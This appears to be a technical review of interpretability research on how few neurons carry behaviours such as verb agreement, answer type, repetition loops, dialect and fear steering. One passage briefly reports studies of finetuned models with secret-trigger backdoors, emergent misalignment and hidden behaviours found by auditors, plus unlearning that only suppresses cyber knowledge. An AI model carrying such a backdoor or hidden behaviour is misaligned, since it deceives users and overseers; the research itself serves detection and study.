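An active neuron adds its whole output direction to the residual stream, which can change thousands of dimensions at once. An effect that looks spread out in the stream may therefore come from only a few neurons. Researchers have changed models' grammar, factual answers and tendency to repeat themselves by intervening on small sets of neurons. But these sets range from one neuron to more than a thousand, and the studies tested them against very different criteria.

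### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on unfinished sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs for finding neurons and 40 for testing them. The two sentences in a pair call for different forms of the same verb. The measure $m$ was the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the other.

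They ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution to $m$, let the top $k$ respond normally, and held all the others at their average activations. Write $m(C)$ for the result, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every neuron held at its average. The score, which they call faithfulness, is

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A second score uses the same formula but holds the selected neurons at their averages and lets the others respond. If the selected neurons explain the behaviour, the first score is close to 1 and the second close to 0. With the best ranking method, about 200 neurons came close to both targets. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 200 is about 0.04% of the total. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.

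This test is demanding because the 200 neurons have to preserve nearly the whole gap between the two verb forms, not just keep the right one ahead. Every other neuron still adds its average contribution, which supplies whatever the sentences have in common, and the attention heads still run and can carry information about the subject to the position of the verb. The formula subtracts the model's performance with all neurons at their averages, so the 200 neurons account for nearly all of the behaviour that depends on neurons responding to the particular sentence.

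A small set of neurons can also be densely connected. When the researchers pruned connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour.

### Why the unit and the ranking method changed the verdict

Many researchers had believed that neurons were a poor unit for compact explanations and that SAE features were much better. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons represented the MLP by its output coordinates, which are residual dimensions. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these coordinates, although Llama has 3.5 times as many neurons per layer as output coordinates. The same factor appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

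A large factor is unsurprising because an experimenter can keep one neuron's contribution by preserving a single number, its activation, while the same contribution is a dense vector across 4,096 output coordinates. If those coordinates are roughly Gaussian, the earlier calculation for gradient rules applies, and keeping almost 80% of the effect takes about 15% of them, or some 600, even when the experimenter ranks them by their estimated contribution to the behaviour. Neurons in the same layer can share those coordinates, so the factor for a whole circuit is smaller than 600.

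Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients. This method takes the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair, $\Delta_u=n_u-n'_u$, and multiplies it by the average slope of $m$ along the way:

$$A_u=\Delta_u\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n_u}\right|_{\,n'_u+\tau\Delta_u}d\tau.$$

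Arora and colleagues approximated the integral in ten steps, each requiring a backward pass. Earlier work had found this method noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which uses one slope from a modified copy of the model. In the copy, the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each gate stay fixed at their values for the input sentence.

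Freezing these parts makes the contributions add up correctly. If a function satisfies $f(cx)=c^k f(x)$, a theorem of Euler's says that

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x).$$

Multiplying each input by its slope therefore divides the output correctly among the inputs only when $k=1$. Normalisation has $k=0$, because doubling the residual stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The inputs' contributions would then sum to zero even though the inputs determine the output. Freezing the normalisation factor makes $k=1$. A gated neuron with a frozen nonlinearity multiplies two linear functions of the stream, which gives $k=2$, so the contributions add up to twice the output and RelP halves them.

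When ranked with RelP, neurons matched SAE features in circuit size. RelP changed only the order in which the researchers added neurons to the circuit. If 200 neurons are enough but a ranking puts the last of them in 2,000th place, a search that works down the list will add 2,000. A circuit found this way therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient circuit, and a poor ranking makes a behaviour look more widely spread than it is. Better rankings also shrank the circuits built from MLP outputs and residual dimensions, so part of their apparent spread came from the method.

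However, RelP only matched the best existing method in Llama 3.1 on a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLPs instead of neurons. Both had an average error of 0.08. In the comparisons with SAEs, the researchers allowed an SAE's reconstruction error to count as a single unit in a circuit. That unit can contain anything the SAE failed to represent, so an SAE circuit may look smaller than it really is.

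The main comparisons are between units and between ranking methods, not between the selected neurons and matched random ones. A suitable control would use neurons that RelP ranks low but whose activations change as much between singular and plural sentences as those of the selected neurons.

### One neuron that switches a capital for its state

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer this by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, the researchers kept the 257 neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their particularly meaningful descriptions, into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

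They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' descriptions. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the group for the general idea of a state had no such effect.

In the group of neurons for saying a capital, the highest-ranked neuron is in layer 23. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by changing this neuron alone.

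The neuron probably helps determine what kind of answer the model gives, rather than storing the capitals themselves. It affects answers about many states, and its output direction is the same each time, so it can't specify Austin for one question and Sacramento for another. The state's name is also a strong competing answer, since the model may already have worked it out as a step towards finding the capital.

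Turning off a neuron can change a model's top answer even if the neuron supplied only a small part of the original answer's logit. Suppose that, relative to a typical word, the capital has a logit of 12 and the state has 10, and the neuron supplies 2.5 of the capital's 12, or about a fifth. Turning the neuron off lowers the capital's logit to 9.5, which makes the state the top answer. The researchers compared the neuron's effect at different strengths, but not with the effects of equally active neurons from the same layer, so it is unclear how unusual its effect is.

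### Readable neurons and distributed facts

Getting a model to state a fact wrongly is harder than getting it to give a different kind of answer, and usually requires changing many neurons. In the first of two posts from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap explain that models recall facts through several paths. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could tell what each one contributed.

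Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts involve too many neurons. They judged each neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in only the 1% or so of cases already mentioned, but the objection about facts still partly holds.

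Cammarata had made a broader argument in October, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

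According to Cammarata, neurons that seem to have unrelated functions gained them step by step during training, with each new function a reasonable extension of the one before. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If this is the usual pattern, changing a neuron will mostly have side effects related to the intended one, although a researcher may have to know the neuron's history to see the relation.

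But these figures measure how many functions each neuron has, not how many neurons contribute to a behaviour, which is what determines concentration. Suppose 500 neurons each raise the logit of wedding-related words by 0.02 and do nothing else. All 500 are perfectly interpretable and together they raise the logit by 10, but the top ten account for only 2% of the effect. Conversely, a behaviour could depend on one neuron that also has three unrelated functions.

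Cammarata's essay gives a reason to expect more neurons per concept in larger networks. In the image models it describes, a small network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A change that concerns all cars then has to involve more neurons in the larger network. The follow-up by inneratom-ai to the sparsity measurements of Tigges and colleagues is consistent with this, since larger dense models needed more neurons per token than smaller ones in the same family.

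Earlier work on where models store facts shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of location. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that amplifying or suppressing a few neurons could make BERT, an early language model, more or less likely to state a fact. The same year, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores individual activations to find which ones recover the correct answer. They also developed ROME, which rewrites facts by editing an MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues then found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where tracing locates a fact need not be the best layer to edit. An edit can override a fact at a layer that isn't its main source, much as a steering vector can change an answer without reproducing the model's usual computation.

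### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes start repeating themselves when they write long lists. Asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, listed the first 47 mostly correctly and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. In other cases, a model repeats the same short phrase until it reaches the length limit. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, looked for small changes to the weights that would prevent both faults.

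They recorded a run that looped and estimated how much each neuron in selected layers contributed to the repeated token, using the neuron's activation times its slope. Then they edited the weights of high-ranking neurons and let the model write complete lists. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by a factor $c$ changes its contribution to the stream by

$$(c-1)\,n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u.$$

Zeroing the weights removes the neuron's contribution. Inverting them ($c=-1$) subtracts that contribution twice, so the neuron suppresses the token it used to promote.

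The required edits varied greatly between models. In E2B, the researchers multiplied one neuron's output weights by −0.8 and another's by 3. In E4B, the next model up, they zeroed three neurons, and in the 31-billion-parameter model they zeroed 1,062. In the 26-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts, they switched off three of the 3,840 experts. They tuned the edits on eight prompts with eight random seeds each, both with and without written reasoning before the answer. For the final test they used new seeds and six new prompts, four of which were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, applying the same operations to the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers.

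| Model | Loops in 128 tuning runs | Loops in 96 new runs | Loops in 96 new runs with a random edit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B, 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B, 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

The E4B result is the strongest case for a small set of neurons. Editing three neurons out of 430,080 removed most of the loops on the new prompts, and none of the random edits did as well, with or without written reasoning. In the 26B model, random edits worked about as well as the selected one, so there is no evidence that the three selected experts matter more than others. In the 31B model, random edits prevented 4.4 loops on average, compared with 10 for the selected edit. With so few loops, chance may explain part of the random edits' effect, but disturbing the layer may also break some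 loops.

The controls match the layer, the operation and the number of neurons, but not how active the neurons are, so the random edits may disturb the models less than the selected ones. Lazaridis and colleagues also used few prompts. When they accounted for variation between prompts, they still found an overall reduction, but the uncertainty interval for each individual model included zero.

Editing a single neuron fixed the fault less well than the paper's title might suggest. Inverting one neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the tuning runs. In the new runs, it prevented five loops but caused three, lowering the total only from 6 to 4. Lists that ended naturally also dropped from 90 to 81. The two-neuron edit prevented more loops but cut some lists short. On prompts with a known set of answers, the model's coverage fell from 80% to 70%.

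### Other neurons can sustain the fault

Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 of E2B that most promoted the loop reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4. In the remaining four, the model got stuck on different constellations in different runs. Other neurons in the layer could evidently sustain the loop too. The three were therefore not necessary by the earlier definition, even though inverting just one of them prevented every loop in the tuning runs. Inversion removes a neuron's contribution and adds an opposing one, which can counteract the remaining neurons. An experiment that uses only inversion could therefore make a redundant mechanism look as if it depends on a single neuron.

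The 1,062 neurons in the 31B model are 0.082% of its total, but all of them are in layer 36. If the model's 60 layers all have the same width, the 1,062 neurons are about 5% of that layer. The edit therefore sounds much more concentrated as a share of the whole model than as a share of the layer.

The researchers found these neurons by combining two rankings. One came from a loop in a list of *Firefly* episodes, where the model tends to get stuck on "The Message". The other came from a list of episodes of *The Wire*, where it tends to repeat "The Detail". With reasoning switched on, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 tuning runs. Different selections gave the following results:

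| Neurons zeroed | Loops in 64 runs |
|---|---|
| 10 to 33 that rank highly for both lists | 9 to 11 |
| 367 from the top 200 for either list | 6 |
| 1,000 with the highest scores for *The Wire* | 4 |
| 1,000 with the highest combined scores | 1 |
| 1,062 from separate rankings for the two lists | 0 |

Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that neurons specific to each prompt help sustain its loop, and that removing only the shared ones is not enough. The table partly supports this, since the combined ranking did better than the ranking for *The Wire* with the same number of neurons. But the shared set was also by far the smallest, so a fair comparison would zero 33 neurons from a single list's ranking.

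These results also don't establish that repetition is more distributed in larger models. The researchers inverted a neuron in E2B but only zeroed neurons in the 31B model, and the two models mostly had different kinds of loop. They did not search exhaustively, so a smaller set of neurons might work in the 31B model. Inverting 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a comparatively small model, reduced the number of repetitive outputs from 181 to 104 out of 400, according to an independent detector.

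The rankings were unstable. Across different loops on the same prompt, the rank correlation between neurons' scores averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model. The top 100 neurons overlapped by 10% and 21% respectively, far above the 1% or less expected by chance, but most of them still changed. The strongest layer in these later measurements never matched the layer the researchers had edited. They therefore use the rankings to find candidates and judge which edits work from the complete lists.

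E2B also shows the gap Hase and colleagues described between finding a fault and fixing it. Removing one layer at a time affected the repeated token most in layers 13 to 15, but the best edit was in layers 10 and 12. Perhaps the later layers write the repeated word once the loop has begun, while the earlier ones affect whether it begins.

At larger token limits, the 26B and 31B models, when edited to prevent repetition, often kept correcting themselves about an episode title until they ran out of tokens. An edit can stop a model from repeating a wrong title without supplying the right one.

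### Output directions as steering vectors

Grammar and list-making are narrow tasks, but steering is often meant to change broader dispositions, such as how readily a model refuses requests. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output directions as steering vectors and found that these vectors steered about as well as trained methods. A Claude model or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what their output directions mean, so the method needs no training or labelled examples.

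Adding $\alpha w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the stream just after neuron $u$'s layer affects the rest of the model exactly as raising that neuron's activation by $\alpha$ at every token would. Steering with this vector is therefore an intervention on one neuron, even if all of the vector's coordinates are large. If steering with it works, the model already has a neuron that writes something useful for steering. But thousands of later neurons may respond to the vector, so its success doesn't show that only a few neurons carry the effect to the output.

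If the neuron's activation normally reaches 5 on a few tokens, holding it 50 higher on every token changes only one neuron but is far outside its normal use. Matching the performance of trained methods shows that the directions are useful. To test whether a particular neuron matters, an experimenter would compare its output direction with those of other neurons in the same layer, after adjusting the strengths so that they change unrelated text equally.

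In the same post, Shone and Dunlap also study dispositions from the opposite direction, comparing finetuned models with their original versions to find the neurons that changed when training gave a model a new behaviour. Some of the finetuned models had learned a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours and suggested that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

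Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to suppress the knowledge instead of removing it. This resembles the neuron that switches capitals for states, since a model's output can change while the information stored in it stays the same.

### What the different tasks require

The numbers of neurons in these studies are hard to compare, because the interventions had to achieve different things.

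| Task | Neurons | What the intervention had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a verb form | About 200 | Preserve nearly the whole logit gap while all other neurons stay at their averages |
| Name a state instead of its capital | 1 | Change the top answer on most of 50 questions |
| Get a fact wrong | Usually many | Overcome several paths to the right answer |
| Avoid repetition in a list | 2 to 1,062 | Prevent a loop somewhere in up to 1,536 tokens |

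The single neuron for capitals only had to change which of two plausible answers the model preferred. If Arora and colleagues had measured how many neurons the model needs to produce the capital's name with all the others held at their averages, the number would almost certainly have been much larger, since 257 passed their threshold on one question. One neuron might also be enough to flip some of the verbs. So these results don't show that facts are concentrated in fewer neurons than grammar.

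Repetition is different again because the model's own text reinforces it. An edit that makes the model slightly less likely to start a loop can prevent hundreds of repeated words. If a model has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each line, it will get stuck in 59% of 88-line lists. Reducing the chance to 0.1% per line lowers this to 8%. A small change in the probabilities at each line can therefore cause a large drop in the number of loops, and the size of that drop doesn't show what share of the activity during a loop came from the edited neurons.

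The repetition study comes closest to having matched controls, because its random edits use the same layer, operation and number of units. These controls support a specific effect in E4B, and in one of the two reasoning modes for E2B and the 31B model. The 200 neurons for grammar passed a stronger causal test, but that test did not control for activity. The neuron for capitals has neither kind of support, although its consistent effect across many questions makes a fluke less likely.

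The evidence for small sets is weaker for broad dispositions. When Li and colleagues silenced refusal units, the effect was smaller on a different dataset than on the original ones. Different neurons may matter for refusing different kinds of request, just as different neurons may have supported the loops for *Firefly* and *The Wire*.

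## Neuron steering and vector steering of the same behaviour

Some researchers steer the same behaviour both through a small set of neurons and with a dense vector. The two interventions usually differ in more than the number of units. They may act in different layers, at different strengths, and by different operations. These differences could explain why the vector works better, but when it does, researchers tend to conclude that the behaviour is distributed.

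### Dialect neurons and dialect vectors

Arabic language models often answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when the user writes in a dialect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried to make two Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, answer in the user's dialect.

The researchers first looked for neurons that respond to some varieties of Arabic and not others. For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was positive in Standard Arabic text and in text from each of six city dialects. They scaled the seven frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two varieties. They kept neurons in the lowest 1% by entropy that were also among the 5% most often active in at least one variety. This gave 677 to 2,026 neurons per dialect in ALLaM and 1,970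 to 3,604 in Fanar, at most 0.6% of each model's total. In ALLaM, about 70% of the selected neurons were in layers 29 to 31. To steer, they multiplied the activations of a dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar.

The dialect vector was the difference in means between residual stream activations on dialect sentences and on Standard Arabic sentences with the same meaning. The researchers used up to 12,000 sentence pairs, presented each sentence as if the model had written it, and averaged the activations over its tokens. They added the vector at one layer, between 19 and 23, for the first 30 generated tokens.

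### How much of the vector the neurons cover

To compare the two methods, Elozeiri and colleagues computed a coverage score. The output directions of the selected neurons in layer $\ell$ span a subspace of the residual stream. If $P_\ell$ is the projection onto that subspace and $v_\ell$ is the dialect vector for the layer, the coverage is

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\lVert P_\ell v_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

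A coverage of 1 means that some combination of the selected neurons could produce the whole vector. The overall coverage is the sum of the numerators over all layers divided by the sum of the denominators.

The score has a simple null. The trace of a projection onto $k$ independent directions is $k$, so for a random vector in $d$ dimensions

$$\mathbb E\left[v^\top P v\right]=\frac{k}{d}\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

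In a model with 4,096 residual dimensions, 500 random directions cover about 12% of a random vector. Real neurons can cover more, because their output directions and the dialect vector may both lie mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. For a better null comparison, Elozeiri and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of unselected neurons, each with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set.

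The selected neurons covered 15.0% of the dialect vectors on average in ALLaM, compared with 11.4% for the random sets. In Fanar, the averages were 7.5% and 4.2%. Random neurons from the same layers would therefore provide more than half of the coverage in each model. The selected neurons covered more than at least 95% of the random sets did for all six dialects in Fanar, but only for the Cairo and Beirut dialects in ALLaM.

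The researchers think the low coverage explains why the vectors steered better than the neurons, but their results for the two dialects they studied most closely do not fit this explanation well. Each steering score in the table is the probability that a response is dialectal multiplied by the probability that it is in the right dialect. A classifier estimated both probabilities, and the prompts were written in the dialect.

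| Model and dialect | Coverage, selected neurons | Coverage, random neurons | Score, no steering | Score, neurons | Score, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 20.6% | 11.5% | 0.306 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 19.3% | 18.9% | 0.168 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 10.3% | 5.0% | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 10.1% | 5.6% | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.410 |

For Moroccan Arabic in ALLaM, the selected neurons covered the vector no better than random ones, yet steering with them worked as well as steering with the vector by this measure. In Fanar, the selected neurons had nearly twice the coverage of random ones, but steering with them worked much worse than steering with the vector.

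Coverage can also be low when a few neurons produce the whole vector, because the score compares each layer's vector only with neurons in that layer, and earlier layers also contribute to the stream. Suppose one neuron in each of 20 layers writes an equal part of the dialect vector, and the parts are perpendicular. Those 20 neurons produce the entire vector at layer 20, but the one in layer 20 covers only 5% of it.

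Coverage also doesn't measure which neurons respond when an experimenter adds the vector. Their response depends on the input weights of later neurons, whereas coverage uses output directions. In the invented network from the first section, only neuron 1 responds to the vector $s$, and its output direction could be perpendicular to $s$. Its coverage would then be zero, although the whole effect passes through it.

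### Multiplying an inactive neuron

The advantage of vector steering was clearer in ratings of quality than in the classifier's results. A Gemini model rated the responses for fluency, coherence, dialect authenticity and formality. With an overall average included, these ratings gave 40 comparisons between each pair of methods. Vector steering did significantly better than neuron steering in 38 of them. Neuron steering did better than no steering in 7 and worse in 20. Human raters mostly agreed with the Gemini model about authenticity, but they found a loss of fluency that it missed. Their fluency rating for Fanar's Moroccan responses fell from 3.9 to 2.2 out of 5 when the researchers added the vector.

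The gap between neuron steering and vector steering was widest for prompts in Standard Arabic, where neuron steering produced no dialect. With vector steering, ALLaM's Egyptian responses scored 4.1 out of 5 for authenticity, but Fanar's scored only 2.2 for Egyptian and 1.1 for Saudi Arabic. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that sparse interventions can reinforce a dialect but not induce one.

The way they steered the neurons may explain this result without any appeal to sparsity. They chose neurons that are active in few varieties, and the sets for dialects had little overlap with the set for Standard Arabic. Many of the dialect neurons are therefore probably close to zero when the model reads and writes Standard Arabic. Doubling an activation of 0.02 gives 0.04, whereas a steering vector has the same length whatever the model is doing. A fairer test would add to each neuron its average difference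 between dialect and Standard Arabic,

$$n_u\leftarrow n_u+\beta\,(\bar n_u^{\text{dialect}}-\bar n_u^{\text{standard}}),$$

and increase $\beta$ until the intervention changes unrelated text as much as the vector does. The same adjustment would allow a comparison with random neurons and random vectors. The researchers used random neurons as a baseline for coverage, but not for steering.

### Fear neurons and a fear direction

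*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) had better controls for the neurons themselves. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. The model rarely rated a building unsafe, giving a red rating to 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set and to none of the other 28. Fear makes people more cautious, so Zhou looked for a representation of fear in the model that might make its ratings more cautious.

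The search used photographs of emotional scenes, filtered to exclude disasters and damaged buildings. Zhou ranked neurons by four measures of how differently they responded to frightening scenes, combined the rankings and kept 256 neurons. The dense directions were the differences in mean activation between frightening and neutral scenes, taken at the last token of the prompt in layers 22, 23 and 24.

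To test whether the model needed the 256 neurons to recognise fear, Zhou set them to zero while it classified new scenes. The model recognised nine fewer of the 70 frightening scenes, a drop of 12.9 percentage points, while its average accuracy on the other three classes hardly changed. Zhou repeated the test with four kinds of control, using 20 random draws of each. One replaced every fear neuron with another from the same layer, matched where possible to within 10% on average absolute activation. In the central 95% of these draws, accuracy on fear fell by at most 2.2 points. Another control repeated the whole selection procedure with shuffled emotion labels, and the same range extended to a drop of 5.0 points. The larger drop from the fear neurons is therefore hard to attribute to their number, layers or typical activity.

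The same neurons had almost no effect on the ratings of buildings, whereas the dense directions had a large one:

| Intervention on the building task | Unsafe buildings rated red, of 37 | All buildings rated red, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Add fear directions | 28 | 38 |
| Subtract fear directions | 0 | 0 |
| Add random directions of the same length | 12 | 14 |
| Double the fear neurons | 11 | 12 |
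| Set the fear neurons to zero | 11 | 12 |

A direction for happiness, built in the same way, also added only one correct red rating. The fear directions made the model more likely to answer red, but no better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest. They added 18 correct red ratings and 10 false ones, and the standard measure of discrimination fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Steering only the first of two stages, in which the model writes a description of the damage, produced 94% of the increase in correct red ratings. Steering only the second stage, with the original description held fixed, produced 6%.

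### Strength, layers and the missing test

Zhou measured steering strength in multiples of a direction's own length. In layers 22 to 24, the fear directions have lengths of 33 to 59, while the residual stream has an average length of about 244 to 391. A strength of 0.5 therefore adds half the average difference between a frightening and a neutral scene, or about 7% of the stream's length, in each of the three layers. If the unit had been the stream's length, the same setting would have added a vector about seven times as long. Even in the smaller unit, strengths of 1 and 2 cut average accuracy on the emotion task's validation images from 61% to below 40%.

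This dose is small compared with the function vectors Shih and colleagues tested, which were 26 and 77 times as long as the model's natural changes. However, the contrast between scenes comes from a single token position, while Zhou steered every token. The effect on the emotion task also varied a lot between samples. At strength 0.5, the share of scenes the model labelled as frightening rose by 46 points on the test images but by only 7.5 on the validation images, although both sets had 280 images from the same balanced collection.

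The dose of the neuron intervention is harder to judge, because these neurons may be nearly inactive when the model is shown cracked walls, and doubling their activations would then change little. A single neuron's activation often has to change by a very large amount to match a steering vector. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), one neuron in a small Qwen model has an output direction of length 0.606, so its activation has to change by 312 to move the residual stream as far as a steering vector of length 189.

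The two interventions also acted mostly in different layers. Zhou defined and added the directions in layers 22 to 24, but only 51 of the 256 fear neurons were in those layers, with the rest elsewhere in layers 17 to 27. The neurons in layers 25 to 27 read the residual stream after all three directions have been added, so they could carry part of the vector's effect even if doubling them alone does nothing. Zhou tested the neurons and the directions separately. A more informative experiment would add the directions while holding the fear neurons at their unsteered values, using a fixed description of the damage so that both runs process the same tokens. If the model still rated more buildings red, those neurons would not be necessary for the steering effect.

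Zhou also compared the fear neurons with 256 neurons in layers 22 to 24 that distinguish unsafe buildings from others, and found one neuron in common. The paper gives the overlap expected by chance as 1.15 neurons, which is correct if all 256 fear neurons are in those three layers. With 51 in those layers, the expected overlap is 0.23. One shared neuron is still unremarkable, since chance would produce at least one about a fifth of the time. But two sets can belong to the same pathway without sharing neurons, because neurons in one layer can drive different neurons in the next.

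### A sparse intervention that beat a dense one

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a few units steered better than a dense vector. The units, which the paper calls neurons, are coordinates of attention heads' outputs, measured before the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. For each of 12 tasks, such as translating English words into French, the researchers compared activations on prompts with ten worked examples to activations on prompts with none. They estimated which coordinates would contribute most to the right answer, then repeatedly adjusted both the choice of coordinates and the amount added to each.

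In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, changing 64 coordinates gave average accuracies of 87% to 98% on prompts without examples, depending on the model and the type of task. Function vectors, added at the best layer for each task, gave 33% to 63%. The unsteered models mostly failed at these tasks, so sparse interventions can induce a behaviour as well as reinforce it. Ernst and colleagues added a chosen amount to each coordinate instead of multiplying its activation, so they could also change coordinates that were inactive.

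Much of the advantage came from tuning. When the researchers skipped the repeated adjustments and used one common strength for all 64 coordinates, accuracy fell to between 53% and 73%. Function vectors are averages, and only their layer is tuned. The comparison on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can insert a given concept into open-ended text, included dense methods that also learn from examples. The sparse method only matched the recent dense ones, and it needed about 1,000 coordinates.

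Some of the chosen coordinates were not specific to the behaviour either. The researchers successfully steered 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, using 256 coordinates for each, and 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the sets. The model's output may be easy to influence through these coordinates whatever the concept. The remaining coordinates carried information about the concept, since related concepts tended to share more of them.

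The choice of unit is also a problem, because the coordinates within an attention head can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. Attention combines its values linearly, so if $R$ is a rotation, replacing the value matrix $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and the output matrix $W_O$ with $R^\top W_O$ leaves the product $W_V W_O$ the same. The individual coordinates of a head's output are therefore as arbitrary in principle as residual dimensions, although training may again leave a slight preference for some axes. The search chose from more than 64,000 coordinates, each of which writes a fixed dense direction to the residual stream, so it might also find 64 useful directions after a random rotation within every head. Repeating the search in such a basis would show whether the effect is concentrated in the model's own coordinates or whether a few well-chosen directions are enough in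 almost any basis.

### When most features are rarely active

Choosing a baseline is even harder with SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applies the entropy measure from the dialect study to SAE features as well as neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, it identifies 540 features specific to one of 15 languages, out of about two million across 16 layers.

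That proportion is tiny partly because few of the two million features could have qualified. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. Each SAE allows at most 32 active features per token, so no more than 320 features per layer can meet this requirement for a given language, or 5,120 in the whole model. The average language had 36 specific features, a number more usefully compared with 5,120 than with two million.

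Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing a language's features made the model worse at that language and had relatively little effect on others. Suppressing the language's neurons had a smaller and less selective effect. They used the same nominal strength for both, which doesn't ensure that the doses were equal. Features identified a text's language much better than neurons did in Llama, but only about as well in Gemma 2.

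### Vectors built from SAE features

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, counted how many features make up a steering vector. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts with 2,048 residual dimensions. For each of five traits, including autonomy and deference, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to elicit more or less of the trait. A linear probe then learned to tell the two kinds apart from their SAE features at the last token. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its probe weight:

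$$v=\sum_j w_j\,d_j.$$

This construction avoids two problems described in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. An SAE's encoder may decompose a steering vector incorrectly because the vector differs from the activations the SAE was trained on, and the encoder cannot assign negative coefficients to features. Yap never passes the vector through the encoder, and probe weights can be negative.

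Of the 16,384 features, 48 held half of the squared norm of the autonomy vector. For the other four vectors, 70 to 113 features held half. Yap calls the vectors extremely sparse. If the weights on all the features were Gaussian, it would take about 2,000 features to reach half.

But most features never had a chance to receive a large weight. Only 64 features are active at a token in most of these SAEs, and Yap generated many of the prompts from templates, so the same features probably recurred. The probe used ridge regression, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any feature that is inactive on every training prompt. The relevant pool is therefore the features that were active at least once. If it contained about 700 features, with weights from a Laplace distribution, the counts would look almost the same as those for autonomy:

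| Share of squared weights | Features in the autonomy vector | 700 features, Laplace weights | 16,384 features, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 48 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 147 | 151 | 5,200 |
| 90% | 228 | 233 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 315 | 309 | 9,100 |

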